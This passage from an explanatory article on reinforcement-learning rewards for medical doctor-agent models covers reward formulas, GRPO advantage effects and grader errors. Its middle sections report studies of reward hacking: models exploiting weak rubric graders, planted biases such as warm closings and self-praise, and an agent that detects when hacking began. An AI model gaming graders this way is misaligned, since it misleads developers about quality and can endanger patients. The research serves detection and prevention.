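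Because penalties are capped, an encounter that has already lost 3 points for a contraindicated action loses nothing more for missing a red flag.

A separate penalty for length rises from 0.1 at 30 turns to 1.0 at 40. Liévin and colleagues added it because the doctor model otherwise went through every possible symptom instead of testing particular hypotheses. By turn 37 the penalty exceeds the 0.67 points for a perfect diagnosis. If a patient reveals the decisive fact only after very long questioning, the model could get a higher reward by guessing earlier. This should be rare, since the median encounter lasted 18 to 23 turns during training.

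### A formula without empathy

DoctorAgent-RL has no score for empathy at all. Feng and colleagues add three parts:

*R* = accuracy + information + compliance

The accuracy score is 5 × (F1 for the diagnosis + F1 for the recommended treatment), so it can reach 10. F1 measures the overlap in words between two texts, from 0 for none to 1 for a complete match. The information score gives the doctor model 1 point for every question the simulated patient answers normally and subtracts 2 for every question the patient refuses to answer. The compliance score subtracts 2 points for a badly formatted question and 5 for failing to give a diagnosis within the allowed number of turns.

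Feng and colleagues chose word overlap to prevent reward hacking, and a sympathetic tone does not raise the score. But word overlap does not account for medical meaning. If the correct diagnosis is "bacterial pneumonia", then "viral pneumonia" gets an F1 of 0.5, although the treatment differs. "Heart attack" gets 0 when the correct answer is "myocardial infarction", which is the same condition.

The information score can also reward a consultation that only looks thorough. In an invented example, the doctor model earns 9 points by asking nine harmless questions and getting nine answers, even though it then gives a wrong diagnosis and useless advice. Another attempt asks three good questions, gives exactly the right diagnosis and offers sensible advice in words that the reference answer doesn't use. It earns 3 + 5 = 8 points. The penalty for refused questions discourages repetition, but a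 cooperative patient will answer many questions that are irrelevant to the diagnosis.

### Baichuan's rewards for fragments and stages

*Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes a training system from the Chinese company Baichuan in which the relative weights of empathy and diagnosis can change with each reply. After each exchange with the patient simulator, the system takes a slice of the conversation, and a language model writes a rubric for the doctor model's next reply. A grader scores only that reply. To train the rubric-writing model, clinical experts gave criteria weights from −10 to +10, taking into account diagnostic accuracy, the logic of the questions, treatment, empathy and ethics.

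Baichuan's developers compared the generated rubrics with experts' rubrics on 100 cases and found 92.7% agreement. But they counted two criteria as agreeing if both concerned the same dimension, such as empathy, even if their content differed. The figure therefore doesn't show whether the model gives empathy and diagnosis the weights a doctor would.

Scoring fragments of a conversation also limits what the reward can capture. If the doctor model asks Wendi for the name of her pill, that question earns points only if the rubric for that moment already rewards it. A correct diagnosis several turns later doesn't raise the question's score.

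In a separate stage of training on single medical questions, *Baichuan-M2* adds a bonus for short replies to a rubric score between 0 and 1. The bonus equals 4 divided by the square root of the reply's length in tokens, so a 400-token reply gets 0.20 and a 1,600-token reply gets 0.10. A reply can receive it only if it scores well enough and belongs to a group of replies that already scores well. If both replies qualify, the 400-token one can score 0.10 lower on the rubric and still tie with the 1,600-token one. This usefully discourages repetition, but it can also reward a reply for leaving out a warning.

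Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Baichuan-M3*, give the company's formula for turning a rubric into a score:

*R* = (Σ *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ − Σ negative *w*ᵢ) / Σ |*w*ᵢ|

*w*ᵢ is the weight of a criterion, and *a*ᵢ is 1 if the criterion applies to the reply and 0 if it doesn't. A reply earns credit for meeting positive criteria and for avoiding faults. With weights of +10 for the right diagnosis, +5 for empathy and −5 for unsafe advice, an empty reply scores 5/20, or 0.25, because it contains no unsafe advice. Adding only empathy raises the score to 0.50, while adding only the right diagnosis raises it to 0.75.

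*Baichuan-M3* divides the consultation into four stages: questioning, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests and making the final diagnosis. Each stage has its own reward, and a consultation moves on only if its quality score for the current stage reaches a threshold. A pleasant interview can't add points to the reward for the final diagnosis, so it can't directly offset a wrong one. The reward for the questioning stage still has to favor the questions that will matter later.

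For health advice, as opposed to consultations, *Baichuan-M3* also checks factual claims and penalizes false or unsupported ones more heavily as the rubric score rises. The penalty almost vanishes below a rubric score of 0.75 and applies nearly in full above 0.95. The aim is to let the model learn to reason before punishing its errors. But this means a mediocre reply loses little for false statements, and in extreme cases it can outscore a better one. If half the content of two replies fails the check, a reply with a rubric score of 0.75 keeps almost all of that score, while one with 0.95 drops to about 0.45. Such a high error rate would be unusual, since fewer than 9% of claims failed even without this training. At an error rate of 10%, the better reply still scores higher, at roughly 0.85 to 0.75.

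### Why the stated weights can mislead

The weights in a formula show how many points each quality can earn, but GRPO learns only from the differences between attempts at the same case. For a reward that is a weighted sum of parts, the distance of attempt *i* from the group's average is

*R*ᵢ − average *R* = Σ *w*ₖ × (*s*ₖᵢ − average *s*ₖ)

where *s*ₖᵢ is the score of attempt *i* on part *k*, *w*ₖ is the weight of that part, and the averages are over the group. As in the heart attack example, a part on which every attempt scores the same drops out, whatever its weight. Otherwise, the influence of a part depends on its weight multiplied by how much its scores vary.

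Four attempts with invented ratings show the effect in ResidencyRL's formula. The other four parts of the formula are the same in every attempt and there are no penalties, so the table includes only the points for diagnosis and communication.

| Attempt | Diagnosis (1 to 5) | Communication (1 to 5) | Points from both | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0 |
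| C | 5 | 1 | 0.67 | −1.4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 0.83 | +1.4 |

Diagnosis has twice the weight of communication, but the standard deviation of the points for communication is 1.7 times as large. The update makes the model more like D, the only attempt with an imperfect diagnosis, and less like C, whose diagnosis was perfect. This trade may be harmless in a single case, because a rating of 4 means that the list of diagnoses includes the right one and has only minor omissions, but it could be dangerous when repeated over thousands of cases.

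The result changes when the attempts reach different diagnoses. If two attempts get the diagnosis completely right and two get it completely wrong, the diagnosis score creates a gap of 0.67 points between them, twice the largest gap that communication can create. So the effective weight of diagnosis depends on how often the model succeeds. At the untrained model's success rate of 86.4% on ordinary cases, all four attempts would succeed in about 56% of groups if every case were equally hard. Real cases vary in difficulty, so even more groups would contain four successes or four failures, and the model would learn little from the diagnosis score in those groups.

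Liévin and colleagues' starting scores also support this for management. On ordinary cases, the six management ratings averaged about 4.4 before training and the three communication ratings about 3.0. If the ratings within each part count equally, the model could gain about 0.16 points by perfecting either its management or its communication, even though management has three times the weight. However, room to improve doesn't guarantee that the model's attempts will vary, and if all four are equally cold, it learns nothing from the communication ratings either.

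The usual form of GRPO gives small differences in communication even more weight, because it divides each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose two of the four attempts in one group get the diagnosis completely right and two get it completely wrong, with everything else equal. In a second group, all four diagnoses are right, but two attempts have a communication rating one step higher than the other two. The reward gap is 0.67 points in the first group and 0.08 in the second. After the division, the better attempts in both groups have an advantage of +1 and the worse ones −1, so one step in communication affects training as much as the difference between a right and a wrong diagnosis. *Baichuan-M2* omits the division, mainly to avoid a bias between tasks of different difficulty, and so preserves the eightfold difference.

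*Baichuan-M3* keeps the division by the standard deviation and deliberately uses it. When a turn has a fault, the system multiplies the consultation's reward by a factor for that turn, about 0.1 for repetition and 0.9 for stiff phrasing. It then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, both calculated before any such reductions. If a consultation earns the group's average of 0.80, a stiffly worded turn in it falls to 0.72. With a standard deviation of 0.20, that turn's advantage is −0.4, but if training has reduced the standard deviation to 0.02, it is −4. *Baichuan-M3* presents this as a natural curriculum, in which the model corrects serious faults first and polishes its style later. That works if the scores have converged because the serious faults are gone. But scores also converge when every attempt makes the same mistake, and the model then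 polishes its style without correcting the mistake.

The training curves in ResidencyRL only partly fit this account. Documentation reached its ceiling almost immediately, and intake, which started weakest, improved fastest. Communication also had plenty of room to improve but rose slowly, while diagnosis started high and kept improving. Some habits are probably harder to change than others, however much their scores vary. The hidden-fact cases may also have helped diagnosis improve by keeping its scores varied.

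## How automatic graders credit answers that fail the criteria

None of these formulas, even one with a veto, can penalize an error the grader overlooks. In rubric-based training, the grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion. It can make a false positive error by giving credit for a criterion the answer doesn't meet, or a false negative error by denying credit for one it does. Suppose one criterion for the man with "indigestion" is to ask whether the pain spreads. Crediting "Tell me more about how you feel" would be a false positive. Giving no credit for "Do you feel it anywhere else, such as your arm?" would be a false negative.

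False positives and false negatives both mislead training, but false positives tend to become more common. If four attempts all fail to ask about the arm and the grader wrongly credits one, that attempt scores above the group's average. GRPO then makes its wording more probable, so the grader gives the same false credit more often in later rounds. False negatives tend to become rarer, because training makes the overlooked wording less probable and the model may find another that the grader credits. But if the grader credits no wording of the question, the model never learns to ask it.

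### A weak grader and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured how false credit grows during training, using single questions rather than consultations. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own weighted rubric. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. After every 25 training steps, a reference panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the answers to 300 held-out questions per subject. The panel used the same rubrics and instructions as the training graders, but its scores did not affect training.

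Before training, the researchers compared possible graders with the panel's majority vote on the untrained model's answers to 1,000 medical questions.

| Grader | Agreed with panel | Credited, but panel rejected | Rejected, but panel credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |

GPT-4o-mini's 83% might look good enough for a cheap grader. But the figure describes answers from a model that had not yet learned what GPT-4o-mini rewards. To follow what happened during training, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate:

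exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

A criterion is newly credited if the training grader credits it now but did not at the previous check, 25 steps earlier. Suppose an answer about chest pain newly earns credit for four criteria: advising an ambulance (weight 10), naming the warning signs (5), explaining why a heart attack can feel like indigestion (3) and using plain words (2). If all three panel models reject the credit for the warning signs and the explanation, the exploitation rate is (5 + 3)/20, or 40%. If only two of the models also reject the credit for advising an ambulance, the rate is still 40%, because only unanimous rejections count.

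In medicine, the rate under GPT-4o-mini rose from 39% at the first check to 65% at the end. Under GPT-OSS-120B it stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. In the science runs, it rose from 63% to 75% under the weak grader and ranged from 19% to 28% under the strong one. The rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points when the researchers trained more capable models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, on the medical questions against GPT-4o-mini.

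The 65% applies only to new credits, not to the model's total score. The model did improve at first, as the panel's score for its medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250. That score then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. Once a model stops improving, false credits make up a larger share of new credits.

The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical experts on about 3,200 judgements, using a measure on which 100 means perfect agreement about both passes and fails. The panel models scored 79.7 to 80.9, the strong grader (GPT-OSS-120B) 80.2 and the weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) 76.3. Since the strong grader matched the experts about as well as the panel did, some of the credits that the panel rejected may have been correct. The weak grader's gap of about four points on existing answers was a poor guide to how much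 worse it would do once a model trained against it.

HealthBench provides a separate check, using criteria that physicians helped write. On 1,000 of its conversations, graded by GPT-4.1, the model trained against the weak grader rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The model trained against the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450. By this measure, training against even the weak grader improved the model, though less than training against the strong one. However, HealthBench is itself a rubric, and a model can score higher on a correctly applied rubric while its answers get worse in other ways.

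### Half-met, implied and loosely matched criteria

GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of why the training graders gave false credit in each of 53,447 cases from the four main runs. A smaller model then sorted the explanations into three types. The explanations omit all medical content by design, so the examples in this table are invented. They use the case of Wendi, whose blood pressure drug, lisinopril, made her lips swell.

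| Type of failure | Share of cases | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only part of the criterion is met | 36.0% | Tells Wendi to stop lisinopril and go to an emergency department | "Stop taking the lisinopril and get some rest." |
| The grader infers what the answer never states | 34.6% | States that lisinopril caused the swelling | "Ask your doctor about a different blood pressure medicine." |
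| The answer matches the topic but not the claim | 29.4% | Warns that the swelling could close her airway | "Swelling of the face can sometimes be serious." |

Each of these answers sounds sensible but lacks the detail that could save Wendi's life or keep the swelling from coming back. A human reader might also fill in the missing step without noticing, but Wendi can't, because she doesn't know that lisinopril can cause swelling.

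The weak grader gave about seven times as much false credit as the strong one, but the mix of failures was nearly the same for both graders, in medicine and science, and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the failures reflect basic limits of grading by rubric rather than the weaknesses of one model. That may be right, but GPT-5.4 wrote all the explanations, and its own tendencies could make the failures look more alike than they are.

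The grading instructions already required graders to mark a criterion as unmet if any part of it was missing, so a stricter instruction may not help much. But they made an exception for criteria that introduce examples with words such as "including" or "such as", where an answer needs to mention only one of the examples. A reply that mentions only fainting would therefore satisfy "lists warning signs such as chest pain, breathlessness and fainting". Crediting that reply follows the rule, but it is dangerous if the patient has chest pain. A developer who needs the doctor model to mention every warning sign should give each one its own criterion.

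### A warning sign that needs no second grader

Regrading with three frontier models is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the trained model's probabilities. The model writes much better answers when it can read the rubric. Even before training, the panel gave its medical answers 0.75 when the rubric was in the prompt and 0.25 when it wasn't. Successful training should make the answers it writes without the rubric more like the ones it writes with it.

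The self-internalization gap measures how far the model still has to go. The model writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then calculate how probable the model finds those same answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

The gap is normally negative, and a value closer to zero means the model relies less on the rubric. If the averages are −1.3 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, the gap is −0.5. If further training raises the average without the rubric to −1.0 and leaves the other unchanged, the gap shrinks to −0.2.

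Under the weak grader, the gap moved towards zero until the middle of training and then stalled or reversed. In all four main runs, its best point came within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak grader's own score was highest at or near the end of training, so it did not show when the panel's score peaked. In the medical runs against GPT-4o-mini, stopping at the gap's best point would have left the panel's score at most 0.13 points out of 100 below its peak at any of the three model sizes. Stopping at the training grader's highest score would have left it between 0.45 and 1.81 points below. The improvement is small, but measuring the gap requires no other model.

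The gap can show that learning has stalled, but it cannot show which credits are false or whether the rubric leaves out a fact. It would also be hard to use with simulated patients. A rubric for Wendi's case would name lisinopril, so a doctor model that had read it would have no reason to ask about her medicines. Its consultations would therefore be a poor standard for a model that has to find out what she takes.

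### Planting a bias in the grader

In ordinary training, researchers don't know in advance which of a grader's weaknesses a model will exploit, or when it will start. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting a known bias:

*R* = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

The clean score, between 0 and 1, comes from a grader that applies the rubric. The bonus is 1 if a second grader finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. In separate runs, the feature was a particular word or phrase, a warm closing remark, praise for the answer itself, or a fixed layout. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, on HealthBench conversations and on general instruction-following tasks. As in the Scale AI experiment, the training used written replies, not consultations with simulated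 patients.

They dated the start of hacking to the step by which the rewarded score had diverged from the clean score and the planted feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. The table gives the HealthBench runs. The untrained model scored 42.8.

| Planted bonus | Step at which hacking began | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 |
| Warm closing remark | 68 | 43.2 |
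| Particular phrase | 91 | 44.4 |
| Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

The bonus for warm closings eliminated nearly all the benefit of training, and the bonus for self-praise left the model worse than it was before training. On the instruction-following tasks, reward hacking began at step 116 for particular words, step 301 for layout and step 478 for self-praise.

Wang and colleagues explain the order by looking at the first 60 steps, before any hacking. On HealthBench, warm closings were about as common in good answers as in poor ones, so training for quality did not discourage them. Self-praise was much less common in good answers, and training for quality discouraged it. If this explanation is right, a grader that gives too much credit for reassuring phrases is especially easy to exploit in medicine, where good replies often contain them anyway. But the explanation rests on only six runs. Two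 others (layout on HealthBench and warm closings on the instruction tasks) showed no hacking, which the researchers think is because those features were rare in those settings.

A bonus worth half the clean scale is also large. With a bonus of 0.3, hacking by phrase began at step 133 instead of step 91. The experiment shows how a model exploits a biased grader but doesn't measure how biased real graders are.

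Because the researchers knew where the hacking began, they could test ways of detecting it. Their detector is a language model agent that reads the training logs, which contain the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores at each step. It is not given the clean score or the planted bias. It compares early answers with late ones, identifies a possible shortcut, counts how often the shortcut occurs at different steps and narrows down where the rise began. In the HealthBench runs, it placed the start at steps 75, 86 and 454, compared with reference points of 68, 91 and 460. Its errors across all six runs with hacking totaled 120 steps, compared with 198 to 420 for general coding agents doing the same task. A simpler monitor that judged sampled steps one at a time missed the hacking in all three HealthBench runs but detected it in the other three.

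At about five cents per run, the agent is a practical check, but it was better at finding when the hacking began than at identifying the cause. In the warm-closings run, it wrongly identified the cause as padding with commentary. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms. The planted shortcuts also leave visible traces, such as a repeated phrase. A detector that counts patterns could easily miss an answer that omits half of a criterion, because the omission leaves no such trace.

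### Graders that read whole consultations

A grader of consultations must read a long transcript and judge questions as well as statements, and sometimes a chain of reasoning. Most of the evidence about these graders comes from comparing their scores with clinicians' opinions.

Doctor-R1's patient simulator, doctor model and grader all start from the same 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, so they may share any medical errors it has learned. In the Scale AI comparison, the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the same family, wrongly credited 37.1% of criteria. That figure doesn't apply directly to Doctor-R1's grader, because this grader reasons before scoring and does more than mark criteria as met or unmet, but it is a good reason to check the grader against doctors.

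Lai and colleagues compared their grader with two physicians, who rated 80 dialogues. The rank agreement between the grader and the physicians was only 0.24, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. The comparison covered very few models, so the figure could change a great deal if two of them swapped places. It therefore doesn't establish that the grader is valid or that it is useless. Lai and colleagues also used their own grader to count safety violations when they tested variants of the reward, and it would probably miss any danger there that it had missed in training.

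ResidencyRL's developers showed clinicians consultations by the trained and untrained models side by side in 97 simulated cases and asked which they preferred. An automatic grader also scored each consultation from 1 to 5 on criteria written for that case. The clinicians preferred the trained model in 85 cases, where the grader typically scored it 0.61 points higher than the untrained model. In the other 12 cases, the clinicians preferred the untrained model or saw no difference, but the grader still typically scored the trained model 0.31 points higher.

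The grader's scores partly tracked the clinicians' preferences, since the trained model's margin was larger in the cases where clinicians preferred it. But if the scores had fully matched the clinicians' judgement, the margin in the other 12 cases would have been zero or negative. The developers suspect that the grader favours the trained model because training had used similar automatic scores. Twelve cases are too few to determine the size of the bias, and the grader may also give thoroughness more weight than the clinicians did. The clinicians' preferences leave little doubt that the trained model was better overall, but the automatic scores probably overstate the improvement.

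Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *TherapyGym*. They trained therapy chatbots on simulated patients and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to grade each session on cognitive behavioural therapy skills, such as setting an agenda and asking for feedback. The grader's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with clinicians' scores, about the same as the 0.58 between two clinicians.

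Huang and colleagues tested whether superficial changes could raise the grader's score by making two altered copies of 320 sessions. In one, they inserted therapy terms into two or three of the therapist's turns without trying to improve the therapy. In the other, they made the turns longer and smoother but added no therapy terms. Neither change raised the score, which runs from 0 to 1. The inserted terms increased the average number of therapy expressions per session from 1.87 to 6.38, but the score went from 0.232 to 0.228. The longer version scored 0.227.

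However, an edited transcript is a much easier test for a grader than training is. The researchers tried two tricks they had thought of in advance, whereas a model in training produces thousands of sessions and repeats whatever scores well. In many of the false credits in the Scale AI experiment, the answer met only half of a criterion or the grader inferred a claim, and no keywords were involved.

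A comparison with clinicians' ratings after training is stronger evidence that the therapy grader remained reliable. The chatbot's average skill score rose from 0.16 to 0.59 according to the grader, and from 0.15 to 0.57 according to two clinicians who didn't know which version they were rating. The clinicians were co-authors, but an outside clinician who rated ten sessions from each version also scored the trained one much higher. If the chatbot had mainly learned to exploit the grader, the clinicians' scores should have risen much less.

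The grader and the clinicians agreed less well about safety. Before training, both put the average rate of violations, such as failing to address a crisis, at 0.38. After training, the grader put it at 0.13 and the clinicians at 0.20. With 20 sessions per version, that difference reflects a handful of judgements, but false credit would also make the grader's rate lower than the clinicians'.

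## Why errors in clinical reasoning are hard to reward

Even an accurate grader can check the wrong thing. It could check the final diagnosis, the steps that led to it, or whether the doctor model notices and corrects mistakes during the consultation, including the patient's. A consultation can score well on one and badly on another.

Suppose the doctor model learns that Wendi takes a blood pressure pill but never asks which one. It then tells her that the pill is an ACE inhibitor, that these drugs can cause swelling without itching or hives, and that she must stop taking it and go to an emergency department. The diagnosis is right and the explanation reads well, but the model made up the fact they both depend on. Many blood pressure pills are not ACE inhibitors, so the same reasoning would lead the model to tell another patient to stop a harmless drug and to miss the real cause of her swelling.

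A grader that compares the diagnosis with the case file gives this consultation full marks, and one that reads only the explanation finds no gap because the invented fact fills it. To catch the error, the grader has to check the conversation and see that nobody named the drug.

Wendi also wrongly suspects an allergy. A doctor model might agree with her at first, then change its diagnosis after getting the name of the pill. A reward for the diagnosis alone gives this model the same score as one that was right from the start, which seems fair. A reward for each step may penalize the early agreement even though the model corrected it, and so train the model not to reason aloud. If corrections earn a bonus, the model could collect it by making mistakes on purpose and then correcting them. Neither Doctor-R1's reward formula nor ResidencyRL's has a separate term for corrections.

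### Where a long consultation goes wrong

A reward for the final diagnosis does not show where an encounter of perhaps twenty turns went wrong. If the doctor model asks a simulated patient sensible questions about her breathing but doesn't ask whether she takes the contraceptive pill, and then gets the diagnosis wrong, the low reward penalizes the breathing questions too. Training can separate the useful questions from the omission only over many attempts.

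Tone is much easier to reward than clinical reasoning. A grader can usually tell whether a single reply is kind without knowing the diagnosis or how the conversation ends. A twenty-turn conversation therefore gives twenty usable ratings of tone, and the grader's random errors largely average out. But the grader can't rate a question about Wendi's medicines without knowing which diseases the answer could rule out.

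In their experiment with rule-based patients, Murphy and Saenz could calculate the value of each question exactly, because they knew how likely every finding was under every condition. They added a credit for it to the training reward:

*R* = *U* − 0.03*n* + λ Σ Φₜ

Here *U* is the value of the final action for the patient's true condition, *n* is the number of questions, Φₜ is the fall in uncertainty after question *t*, and the constant λ is the weight given to that fall. Uncertainty is measured by entropy, which is zero when one condition is certain and 0.693 when two conditions are equally likely. An answer that makes one of those two 90% likely lowers the entropy to 0.325, a fall of 0.368. With λ = 0.1, the question adds 0.037 to the reward, slightly more than the 0.03 deducted for asking it.

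The table shows results for the task of working up acute symptoms. The last column gives the share of moderate-risk cases in which at least one of twelve attempts came close to the best possible score.

| Training | Average score, without the credit | Questions asked | Moderate-risk cases with a near-best attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 2.5 | 26% |
| Outcome only | 0.285 | 1.8 | 38% |
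| Outcome plus credit for questions | 0.313 | 2.1 | 67% |

The credit helped, but the model still asked far fewer questions than the best strategy, which asked almost four. The number of questions also depended on the size of the credit, λ. In the dose-adjustment task, where the best strategy asked three questions, the model asked 1.2 with λ = 0.03, 2.7 with λ = 0.1 and 4.1 with λ = 0.2. Even at λ = 0.1, its average score was slightly below the untrained model's, so asking close to the right number of questions did not by itself lead to better decisions.

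There is a further problem with this credit. When the falls in uncertainty are added up, everything in the middle cancels:

Σ Φₜ = entropy at the start − entropy at the end

Murphy and Saenz give GRPO only this total, so the update still doesn't single out the question that made the difference. A surprising answer can even lower the total. Suppose the man with "indigestion" has a 90% chance of something harmless, and his sweating raises the chance of a heart attack to 50%. Uncertainty has gone up, so the question about sweating gets negative credit. Asking it still reduces uncertainty on average over all patients, and a correct final action earns a separate reward, but in this case the credit discourages a question that may save the patient's life.

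*FaithMed* (2026), which trains models to search for and apply medical evidence, rewards each step separately. It compares each step only with other steps at a similar point and with similar evidence, so a good search can earn credit even if the final answer is wrong. This method needs a judge, usually another language model, to assess every step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such process rewards are easier to hack than outcome rewards if they are badly specified.

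### Finding planted errors in medical notes

The simplest tests of whether language models can judge medical reasoning use written notes. The best-known benchmark, MEDEC, has 3,848 clinical texts, some with a planted error in the diagnosis, management, treatment, medication or organism causing an infection. *Medmarks* (2026) describes the task as deciding whether a text contains an error, finding the sentence with the error and correcting it. *MEDEC* (2024) reported that language models did well but doctors did better.

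*MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to ten kinds of error and to English, Chinese and Arabic. For most cases, the researchers took an exam question and wrote two versions of a patient's note, one with the right answer and one with a plausible wrong answer. One example of a diagnostic error is a note that misdiagnoses a heart attack as acid reflux despite chest pain and an abnormal heart tracing.

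Pairs like these allow a stricter test than F1, which here combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged notes that actually contain errors. If half the notes contain an error, a model that flags every note still scores 0.67. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, therefore counted how often a model both flagged the note with the error and accepted the correct version, reading each separately. They tested 15 open models on four sets of notes in English, Chinese and Japanese.

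| Model | Faulty notes flagged | Correct notes cleared | Both notes in a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | 69.4% | 51.4% | 28.0% |
| UltraMedical 70B | 47.0% | 73.5% | 25.7% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 56.4% | 49.4% | 12.1% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 94.2% | 7.2% | 4.6% |

Thirteen of the 15 models judged both notes correctly less than 25% of the time, the rate expected from tossing a coin separately for each note. A model can fall below that rate without being worse than chance on single notes, because the two notes differ by one sentence and it tends to give both the same verdict. Qwen 3-8B was slightly better than chance on single notes. But a grader that gives the right and wrong versions of a note the same verdict is no use for training, since GRPO learns only from differences in score.

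A grader's explanation can point to the crucial sentence even when its verdict fails to distinguish a faulty note from a correct one. When a model flagged both notes in a MEDEC pair, it had cited the faulty sentence in the faulty note about 70% of the time. In 38% of these pairs, it cited the corresponding sentence in both notes.

GPT-5 mini, the only proprietary model in the study, got 42.3% of the MEDEC pairs right, against 24.3% for the best open model. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than any of these. But developers often use small models as graders because training needs so many scores, and Doctor-R1's grader is built on Qwen3-8B. That grader also has a doctor's reference reply, which should help it, so the 12.1% doesn't apply to it directly.

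These tests all replace a correct statement with a wrong one. In a consultation, the dangerous error is often an omission, such as not asking a patient with a slipped disc about bladder trouble, which leaves no faulty sentence to find.

### Graders that check each step

A process reward model is a grader trained to score every step of a chain of reasoning. The main difficulty is getting the labels it learns from. One automatic method lets a language model continue from a given step several times and counts how often it reaches the right answer:

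label for step *i* = continuations that reach the right answer / all continuations

On a hard case, this method can give a sound first step a low label because the model goes wrong later. If nine out of ten continuations fail, the step gets 0.1. The method can also give a bad step a high label, as it would with the invented claim about Wendi's pill, which leads straight to the right diagnosis.

*Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to judge each reasoning step against medical documents and the known answer. It then trains a smaller model on these judgments and uses that model to choose among up to 64 attempts at the same question. With 8-billion-parameter models, this method scored 80.35% on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and it improved base models by up to 13.5%. These results measure only final answers, and a grader can help pick the right answer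 without being good at finding faulty steps.

In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested individual reasoning steps. They took 6,500 medical questions, each with a correct chain of reasoning, and planted 14 kinds of error in copies of the chains. A team of 86 physicians reviewed the material. In one example, the altered chain includes an invented result for AFP, a blood marker for certain tumours. Two later steps rely on that result, yet the chain still ends in the correct diagnosis, an immature teratoma. An outcome reward, which depends only on the final diagnosis, would give both versions the same score.

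| Grader | Faulty steps caught | Correct steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.5% | 69.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 85.7% | 15.9% |
| Meditron3-8B | 9.7% | 96.4% |
| Med-PRM | 83.8% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on similar examples | 75.7% | 95.2% |

Training raised Qwen3-8B's combined score for catching faulty steps and accepting sound ones from 57.5% to 86.6%, compared with 75.4% for GPT-5.4. However, the test errors came from the same process as the training errors and may differ from the mistakes a doctor model makes on its own.

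The trained grader caught 97.5% of steps with wrong numbers or calculations, but only 68.8% of missed safety checks and 53.4% of missing prerequisites, such as recommending a scan with contrast dye without first checking kidney function. Including examples of missed safety checks in the training data raised their catch rate by 20 percentage points, but including examples of missing prerequisites raised theirs by only 7.

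Overconfident wording did not seem to mislead the graders much. On chains in which a step confidently contradicted the patient's facts, frontier models averaged 70.8% on the combined score, about the same as their overall 70.4%. They did worst, at 64.5%, on chains with unnecessary steps, such as an MRI scan for a patient who clearly has appendicitis. This is some evidence that unnecessary steps are harder for a grader to spot than confident contradictions. But many chains contained several kinds of error, and the graders never had to choose between a fluent wrong answer and a clumsy right one.

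Yun and colleagues score a whole chain of reasoning by its worst step, which suits medicine because one bad step can kill a patient. But if this score is used as a reward, a model that makes a mistake and then corrects it earns no more than one that never notices. Longer chains also give the grader more chances to reject a correct step. If a grader accepted each correct step 74.3% of the time and its errors were independent, it would pass a correct ten-step chain only about 5% of the time. Real errors probably cluster, so the true figure should be higher, but a doctor model could still raise its reward by showing fewer steps.

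When Zheng and colleagues' trained grader picked the best of 64 attempts by this rule, accuracy was lower than with a majority vote in five of six comparisons. Weighting the votes by the grader's scores improved accuracy in all six, by 0.24 to 1.10 percentage points. GRPO does not combine the grader's scores with a majority vote, so a grader that is good at finding errors may still be a poor guide to which attempt to reinforce.

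Process rewards work better when fixed rules determine whether each step is correct. *Beyond Outcome Verification* trained models to assess the risk of bias in medical studies, a task with published criteria that a program can check. Rewarding correct steps gave a 6.5% higher F1 than rewarding only the final rating. Few parts of a diagnostic interview have such strict rules.

### Rewarding better questions

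*Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions* (Li, Mun and colleagues, 2025) bases ALFA, a training method for clinical questioning, on six attributes of a good question. Three apply to questions in any conversation, which should be clear, focused and answerable by the listener. The other three are medical accuracy, relevance to the diagnosis, and not leading the patient towards one answer.

In one study, researchers took follow-up questions from a medical forum on Reddit and had a language model rewrite each one to be better or worse on a single attribute. They then trained small models on about 80,000 pairs of these versions to prefer the better one. In a test with simulated patients and 302 multiple-choice cases, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 88.1%, a 56.6% reduction in diagnostic errors.

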